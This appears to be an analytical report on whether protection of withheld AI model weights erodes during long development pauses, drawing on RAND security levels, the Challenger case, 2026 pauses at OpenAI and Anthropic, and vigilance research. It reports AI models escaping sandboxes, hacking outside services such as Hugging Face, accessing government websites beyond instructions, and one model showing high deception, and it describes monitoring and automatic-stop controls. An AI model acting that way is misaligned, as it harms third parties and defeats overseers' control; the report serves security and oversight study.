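# Erosion of security discipline and funding at an AI developer during a prolonged pause

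## What a long pause asks of the people guarding an AI model

In AI development, a pause is a deliberate halt to training, releasing or internally using more capable models, whether chosen by the developer or imposed by a government. If the pause begins after a model has been trained, somebody has to protect the model's files from theft until the pause ends, which could take weeks or years. There are serious arguments both that this protection would weaken over a pause of years and that it would grow stronger.

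### Why a theft is final

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Withheld weights are those that a developer neither releases nor sells access to. RAND, a US research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would want weights because they are the product of everything expensive in AI: computing power, data and years of algorithmic refinement. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

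A developer that serves a model over the internet can close an abusive customer's account, block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. These measures don't work on a stolen copy running on someone else's machine, and the thief can duplicate that copy at will. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. During a pause, a developer's worst week of security therefore matters more than its average, because three years of careful guarding do not offset a successful theft in the fourth.

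Some features of model weights help the defender. They run to terabytes, so moving them takes time and leaves traces, and a developer can keep them in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. But developers can easily lose track of copies of the weights. They save checkpoints during long training runs so that they can recover from a crash, and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. If a developer forgets to protect one, an attacker can steal the model from it, however well the other copies are guarded.

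Five kinds of work have to continue throughout a pause. Access control determines who may access the weights and through what software. Monitoring records each interaction and flags unusual ones. Patching fixes newly discovered flaws in the surrounding software. Staff vetting checks the people who have access, and repeats the checks because debts, grievances and loyalties change. Physical protection includes guards, locks, cameras and searches for hidden devices. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-in, and warns that stronger defenses against one kind of attack do not compensate for weak defenses against another. A developer therefore can't make up for neglected patching by hiring more guards.

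### RAND's five security levels

RAND also supplied the scale that most people in the field now use, which runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also writing for RAND, restate the scale with the rough size of the operation behind each level.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of one operation |
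|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
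| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The number of independent security layers in RAND's benchmarks doubles with each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The protection RAND describes is also less certain at the top. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND built the scale from interviews with more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels and disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously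 hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgment that nobody has been able to test in public.

The leading developers are some way below the top security level. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That is enough to stop criminals but not a competent intelligence service. A developer that paused today would therefore begin with protection that states can probably defeat, and it would need hardening (a rise over time in the protection actually delivered) just to reach an adequate level.

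### Four routes of erosion

Erosion is a decline over time in actual protection, regardless of the written rules. According to the erosion hypothesis, long, uneventful guard duty tends to cause it. This could happen in four ways, and each should leave a sign that an outsider could look for.

One way security can erode during a long pause is that guards and analysts become less attentive, because they see almost nothing happen if the pause goes well. Laboratory and airport studies describe two relevant weaknesses. The vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, and the prevalence effect is a tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Real attacks are too few to reveal either effect at a given site, but drills can. RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes staged attempts to steal the model's weights. If staff miss more of these attempts than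 they did a year earlier, or take longer to respond, that is a sign they are tiring.

Another is the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which people come to accept repeated departures from a rule because nothing bad has followed. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) studied the space shuttle that broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. Vaughan found in the archives an organization that followed its own procedures, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The website Psych Safety summarizes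 the case the same way, saying that no rules were broken and that the launch came from conformity to norms. When shuttles came back with damaged seals, engineers reviewed the damage and applied a fix, managers formally accepted the remaining risk, and the next shuttle flew. Each review took the previous one as its baseline, so the amount of damage considered acceptable rose over several years without anyone noticing how much.

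At a weight store, the same process might begin when a camera breaks and a patrol takes its place as a compensatory measure, a temporary substitute for a broken safeguard. Nothing happens, the repair is put off, and after a year the staff treat the patrol as normal. They also get worse feedback than NASA did. Shuttle engineers could examine the seals after each flight, but a data thief leaves the original in place, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, quoted at length in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, similarly complains that, with AI products, organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. The signs of this drift are the number and age of temporary exceptions, and rules that managers have rewritten to match practice. An audit against the current rules may well find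 nothing wrong, so the auditor needs the rules from the first day of the pause.

Patch debt, the backlog of known software flaws whose fixes have not been installed, is easier to measure. Even if a model never changes, people keep finding flaws in the operating systems, door controllers and monitoring tools around it. RAND gives two examples of the harm a backlog can cause. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that dated from 2010 to 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. Tracking the number of unpatched flaws and the age of the oldest serious one shows whether the backlog is growing.

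Defenses can also weaken even when every available patch is installed. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two companies brought forward an encryption change that had been several years away, after their own AI research exposed weaknesses in existing cryptography. RAND's levels are defined by the attackers a system can withstand, so a store of model weights that stays the same will fall to a lower level as attackers improve.

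The last route is money, because withheld weights earn nothing and guarding them costs the same every month. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, gives two general reasons why AI companies spend too little on security. A company bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of its systems could do, and a company that invests heavily on its own falls behind rivals that don't. If all the leading developers pause together, a large security bill puts none of them at a disadvantage, but a developer that pauses alone pays to guard its weights while its rivals collect revenue. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* counts underfunded maintenance among the cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades, which suggests that companies are tempted to underfund security even without a crisis. Cuts probably show up first as vacant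 posts, postponed outside tests and overdue background checks, well before anyone announces a smaller budget.

These routes reinforce one another. A vacant post lengthens the patch backlog, and a long backlog makes people more likely to grant exceptions. It is still useful to distinguish the routes because they need different remedies, since a generous budget won't keep a bored analyst alert, and patches still have to be installed even when analysts are alert.

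### The case for hardening

Much of the difficulty of protecting weights comes from using them. RAND assumes that commercial models must be available online at all hours, and it treats this as a serious limit on how far a developer can isolate them. Withheld weights have no customers, so they don't need to be online. At SL5, RAND would keep weights on a network with no outside connection except when they are in production use, which never happens in a complete pause. An idle model also can't act on its own, which rules out the kind of escape that OpenAI's policy paper describes. In that case, models running with reduced safeguards during a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

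Fewer people also need access to the weights during a pause. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether a developer must cut the number of people authorized to access weights to the "low tens". Some said weights could not be secure otherwise, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND describes this as a trade-off between security and productivity. When no product team is waiting for the model, restricting access sacrifices much less productivity, and it leaves fewer people for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or blackmail.

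Stable code also makes tampering easier to detect. At SL3, RAND recommends frequent comparison of each system with a "gold image", a stored record of its correct configuration. In a busy research company, legitimate changes produce so many differences that suspicious ones are hard to spot. In a store where almost nothing should change, any difference or access is worth investigating. Software can report every access automatically, so detection depends somewhat less on human attention. Disconnecting a system exposes it to fewer attackers but complicates patching, because staff have to bring updates in by hand, and RAND lists portable devices as a method of attack.

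A long pause might also provide time for protections that take years to put in place. The clearest guide to which ones is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together security staff from AI developers, data center operators and government specialists. The draft concentrates on measures with long lead times because nobody can add them at short notice. The aim is to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, or within six months according to the draft itself. Meeting that timeline requires years of preparation beforehand, and the target date for having the option is 2028 or 2029.

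Buildings are the clearest example. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding must stop electromagnetic signals from leaking out, and builders should design it into the structure as far as they can. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material lies open in the room and within fifteen if it is in locked containers. These limits also give a fixed standard for measuring vigilance. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, and he put the cost of full-scale secure data centers in the tens of billions of dollars. He also proposed small pilot sites that could double as "emergency" stores for models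 that turn out to be critical only after training, which is close to the situation of a developer that has just paused.

Hardware is the slowest item on the list. The draft calls for AI chips that keep their memory closed to the host computer, encrypt the traffic between chips and run only approved code. Designers have to build in these features before a chip is manufactured, so a developer must approach chipmakers while the design is still open. But the features mostly protect weights during computation, when the data has to be unencrypted, so they may matter less than anything else on the list for a model that nobody runs.

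The workforce requirements are harder to avoid. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues sort all positions into five tiers of sensitivity, with rescreening every 18 months at the bottom and every 13 months at the top. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. This sets a minimum number of custodians, because the developer must be able to cover night shifts, illness and resignations. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has inherent limits and that companies may need government help. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI developers are already recruiting from the intelligence agencies.

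How well this argument holds in practice seems to depend on whether the weights are really idle and whether the developer expects a long pause. Many pauses would stop a release while researchers kept studying the model, perhaps to find out what was wrong with it, so the access lists, changing code and network connections would all remain. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks or months, and a finance department is unlikely to approve a shielded building for a delay that should end next month. If managers extend a pause one month at a time, it could last for years without ever justifying a project that long.

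### Evidence from older cases

Pauses that short can't show what happens in the fifth year of guarding a model, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Another RAND report has already taken this approach, drawing lessons for AI developers from how nuclear, chemical and health care organizations come to comply with security standards.

The most useful cases are those where people guarded something dangerous for years, often with little happening, and outsiders later examined how well they did it. The uranium store at Y-12 in Tennessee, the US Air Force's nuclear units after the Cold War, Russian nuclear sites in the 1990s and the remaining stocks of smallpox virus all fit reasonably well. They are better evidence about guards, rules and budgets than about software, because none of them involves a digital file. For software and corporate budgets, companies such as Equifax and Twitter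 are closer comparisons, though neither was guarding anything like a withheld model. The comparison also needs places where protection improved, because choosing only disasters would guarantee the conclusion that protection erodes.

Even carefully selected cases are biased, because failures are better documented than successes. A break-in produces an inquiry, testimony and often a published report. Similarly, the loss of a shuttle led to Vaughan's 620-page book. A store that goes thirty years without trouble leaves little record, and its managers have good reasons to keep the details secret. The record can also miss failures. Some apparent successes may be thefts that nobody has noticed, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. We therefore can't estimate how often protection erodes from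 the share of known cases that ended badly. The cases are better evidence of how it erodes, because an inquiry can establish which safeguard failed first, how long it had been failing, and who knew.

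## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work on new models more than once. None of these pauses stopped a whole company, and most of those whose length is known lasted weeks. They are still the most direct evidence available about AI developers, because both companies published accounts of how they changed their security during them.

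### What OpenAI stopped

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the first halt followed the Hugging Face breach in July, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services. OpenAI then paused inference (running trained models) in its research clusters for frontier-model jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Engineers restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI describes these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18.

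A second problem had already come up on August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, the internal rulebook it first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the threshold. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

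On August 18, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. The company described the pause in the past tense. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and test the safeguards. Many Astra jobs also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune.

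OpenAI later decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came out on September 3, at first to a limited set of organizations. That was less than four weeks after the August 7 finding.

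A further halt came later that month, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization, and paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, places this in the week before September 28. The company gave no date for resuming and said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

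On September 28 OpenAI also confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026).

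GPT-6.1 Astra is a finished model that OpenAI decided not to release. If OpenAI kept the weights, it is the closest of these cases to the subject of this report. The reasons Jain gave concern the model's behavior, not who can still access the weights or whether researchers still run it.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's first pauses also followed incidents. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems on three occasions, after an outside testing organization mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4, from a test in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its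 own. For several weeks it had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. By the end of August both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

Outside observers may not learn of a pause when it begins. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's later account suggests that some of its own training was probably already on hold that day. Anthropic told the public nearly two weeks later.

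The next pause, which did not follow an incident, was at Anthropic. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The models already on sale stayed available.

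Some coverage conflated this delay with two other measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the passages he quotes from Amodei's essay describe separate decisions. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Both decisions concerned existing models, whose weights had to be guarded. The six-week delay postponed pretraining, so there were no new weights to steal during that period.

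Anthropic also has models that it does not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), describes two that appear in the company's August report. One is broadly similar to Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. The other is somewhat more capable, and Anthropic is keeping it for internal use, so the company can't simply take that model's weights offline.

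The US government also asked for a pause, and the request stayed secret for months. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to stop that work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not establish whether all of them stopped.

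### How security changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened security considerably during the year. The table lists the main changes they reported in August. Anthropic made some of its changes in the spring, before any of its pauses.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of workloads | Stronger sandboxes (sealed computing environments) for code that models write and other untrusted software | More robust isolation for high-risk cybersecurity tests; tighter sandboxes for other work |
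| Internet access | Network controls meant to hold even if an attacker compromises one workload or supporting service | Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default |
| Standing access | Fewer standing privileges; removal of potentially vulnerable shared services | Fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data |
| Monitoring | Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators | A classifier blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person |

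The companies made most of these changes to contain their models, but many would also help prevent theft. Blocking a cluster's outbound traffic makes it harder for an intruder to copy out terabytes of weights. Standing access, which is permission that stays open between tasks, is as useful to a bribed employee as to a misbehaving agent. Measures aimed specifically at theft get less space in the August accounts. On August 7, OpenAI listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models but gave no details. Anthropic did not make the security of weights a main reason for a pause until November.

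OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though the figure varied a lot between jobs. This overhead would shrink toward nothing if the models stopped running, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of guarding idle weights, where the main expenses are staff and buildings.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In OpenAI's description, people make this decision, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls the pause automatic.

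The distinction would matter more in a long pause. A team that has cleared dozens of false alarms may dismiss the next alarm too quickly, and Anthropic reported a similar problem. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

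OpenAI has since moved toward automatic stops. In late September it proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that it also proposed that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that performance reviews should cover their responsibility for safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs in environments without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. Over a long period of monitoring, controls like these should be more reliable than a rule that depends on a tired person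 choosing to interrupt a colleague's work.

Anthropic's largest reported transfer of staff began before any of its pauses. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic greatly improved its security while still training and selling models, so a developer evidently doesn't have to pause to do this.

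The November delay came with another transfer of staff. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work, including alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. These employees build new models, so the move supports the idea that a pause frees skilled staff for security. It would be more informative to know how many stay once pretraining starts. Some of their work, such as a default block on outbound traffic, will last without them at least until somebody grants an exception, but tasks such as reviewing alerts and logs need somebody every day.

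In another episode that spring, haste weakened safeguards at Anthropic. The company was producing training environments faster than its staff could vet them, and messy code had accumulated in the surrounding software. Some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning as training material, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze gave staff time to find and fix what had gone wrong, which suggests that a pause could remove one important source of erosion, though it might introduce others.

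### How much a short pause can show

In almost every case here security improved, at least according to the company, as would be expected when improving safeguards was usually the reason for the pause. A developer that stops work to fix its defenses has a list of repairs, a deadline and the attention of senior managers. The erosion hypothesis concerns the period after the repairs are finished, when the only job left is to maintain those defenses.

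The pauses were also too short to test most of the four routes. Two weeks is not long enough for people to start treating a temporary patrol as normal, and the backlog of unpatched software after six weeks may be no worse than usual. Security staff spent the summer responding to incidents and rebuilding systems while journalists and officials watched, and they faced overwork and too many alerts rather than boredom.

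The companies were not short of money either. Customers kept paying for existing products throughout, and Anthropic announced its pretraining delay less than two weeks after raising $81 billion in its stock offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Neither company has yet had to choose between guarding a withheld model and staying solvent.

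It also seems unlikely that either company would choose to stay paused for years while its rivals carried on. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A pause of several years would therefore probably come from a government or an agreement between companies. Security staff might then resent the pause or expect it to end any day, and a company waiting for permission to resume has less reason to invest in security than one that chose to stop to fix problems.

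Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which is a serious weakness because both have an interest in appearing careful and neither published measurements that an outsider could use to compare its security before and after its pause. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would come forward if the pause were a sham. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

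The accounts are more credible where they disclose embarrassing facts. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. When it ran automated checks on transcripts of recent tests, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to outside systems being compromised. The company had not noticed these faults while they were harmless, and Vaughan's normalization of deviance tends to begin under that condition.

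The Financial Times report put both companies at or just below SL3 in December, which offers a rough outside check. There is no comparable rating from the spring, so nobody can say how far the year's hardening had raised their security level.

### Whether written standards held

The rules also changed in this period, and not every change increased protection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities through a series of AI Safety Levels, which are separate from RAND's similarly named security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect model weights against attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies.

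About a week before that, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that its security no longer had to withstand insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drew attention to the change on LessWrong. Anthropic treated the change as minor, but Greenblatt was less sure because outsiders did not know what share of employees had such access. That share matters because a foreign service trying to steal the weights would most want to recruit people with access, and RAND includes insiders among the attackers that an SL3 system should stop.

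A dispute followed over whether Anthropic was meeting even the narrower standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that a developer's weights can be no safer than the data centers that run them, and Anthropic's models run on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He reasoned that if the standard covers corporate espionage, it has to cover espionage by those companies too, and he doubted that Anthropic could stop someone with their physical access. Jason Clinton, one of Anthropic's security leaders, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where its models ran, including the cloud. Clinton thus denied that Anthropic had exempted its cloud partners, but he didn't establish whether the protections would work against them, which an outsider can't find out without testing or inspection.

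In February 2026 Anthropic changed its commitment to pause. Under the original policy, the company would stop training more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up. Under the new version, it commits to delaying development only if it considers itself the leader of the AI race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It reasoned that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals continued.

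In 2026, both companies were stricter in practice than their written standards, so judging them by written commitments alone would overstate the erosion. Within ten months of weakening its promise, Anthropic had paused some of its training, held back releases and delayed pretraining, none of which the new wording plainly required. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework, and it had already begun to apply one.

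Voluntary restraint is less reassuring in a long pause because it depends on the views of the people in charge, who may leave or change their minds over several years. The ASL-3 episode also shows that a company can easily revise a standard shortly before it has to meet it. Anthropic made that change openly, however, so it was not the unnoticed drift that Vaughan described.

### The October intrusion

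In October 2026, six months after Anthropic began its security drive, outsiders broke into the company. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said exposed some customers' contact and account details but did not reach model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports both accounts.

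If Anthropic is right, the separation between its office software and its weights held, as it should when one part of the network fails. The only public evidence for this is the company's own statement. The intrusion still increased the risk to the weights, because someone who can read salaries and private messages can work out who has access to them, and perhaps who is unhappy or short of money.

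The attack came through another company's product. A developer can't easily remove that risk by pausing, because it would still need payroll, email and customer records, and would still depend on its suppliers to secure them. Neglect might appear first in these ordinary systems, because managers who are short of staff would probably put protecting the model weights ahead of maintaining office software.

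### Who outside could notice erosion

Evaluators working inside the company probably have the best view of its security. Anthropic has given outside groups what it calls "employee-like access", according to Johnson. The groups include METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A person with that kind of access could hear that guards are patrolling in place of a broken camera, or that a security post has been empty since spring. But they might not look, since all of these groups have plenty to do in testing the models.

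Outside investigators' access can also expire. METR's separate investigation of the July incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. But Anthropic says the initial agreement lasts eight weeks and that both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would help most in the later years of a pause, when a company has less to gain from publicity about its openness.

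The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, has far greater technical resources. It plays a key part in the government's voluntary program for testing models, and its deputy director said in August that it wants access to all models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that he did not name the participating companies. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

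This gives the government real influence over whether a model comes out. It is less clear whether anyone in government inspects how a company stores the model afterward. Intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work on encryption, and VandeHei notes in the same passage that the companies secure and police themselves. The NSA might well learn of a theft through its own spying before the developer did. But a warning after the weights are stolen would be of limited use, and the public might never hear of it.

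A company can't withdraw from a state law when it loses interest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that address the security of unreleased weights. OpenAI (2026) published its framework in May, partly to meet this law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. That part of the reporting duty would not apply if a thief copied a withheld model and kept it for later.

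The law's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful here, because employees will usually see a decline in security long before an outsider can. But a pause might leave only a small group of custodians, so there would be fewer people who might object to a skipped inspection, and managers could identify each of them more easily.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold today. A smaller developer whose revenue collapsed during a long pause could fall below it and no longer be subject to these requirements while it was also running out of money for security.

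Illinois comes closest to requiring regular inspections. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Annual audits could reveal a gradual decline that a single visit would miss, provided the auditors check how the weights are guarded in practice and compare their findings with the previous year's.

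## Laboratory and airport studies of people watching for rare events

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Psychologists have studied the problem ever since, first in laboratories and later among airport screeners, radiologists and computer security staff. Their work leaves little doubt that people who watch for something rare will often miss it. There is much less evidence for the erosion hypothesis's prediction that they miss more each year.

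### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth had subjects watch a blank clock face for about two hours. Its single pointer moved in small, regular steps, and subjects had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. In his results, published in 1948, subjects caught roughly 85% of the jumps in the first half hour and roughly 75% in the second, and they did no better after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, note that misses started to rise after 10 to 15 minutes and that performance was at its worst after about 30.

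Motivation didn't prevent the decline. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long, and Mackworth found that urging subjects to concentrate made no difference. But *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that the decline was reduced or removed by a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling subjects how well they were doing.

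### Rarity and the miss rate

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how the frequency of targets affects how often people miss them. Volunteers searched for target objects in pictures made to resemble X-rayed baggage. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did, a fourfold increase that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also cites. This is called the prevalence effect, and it can occur even when people aren't tired.

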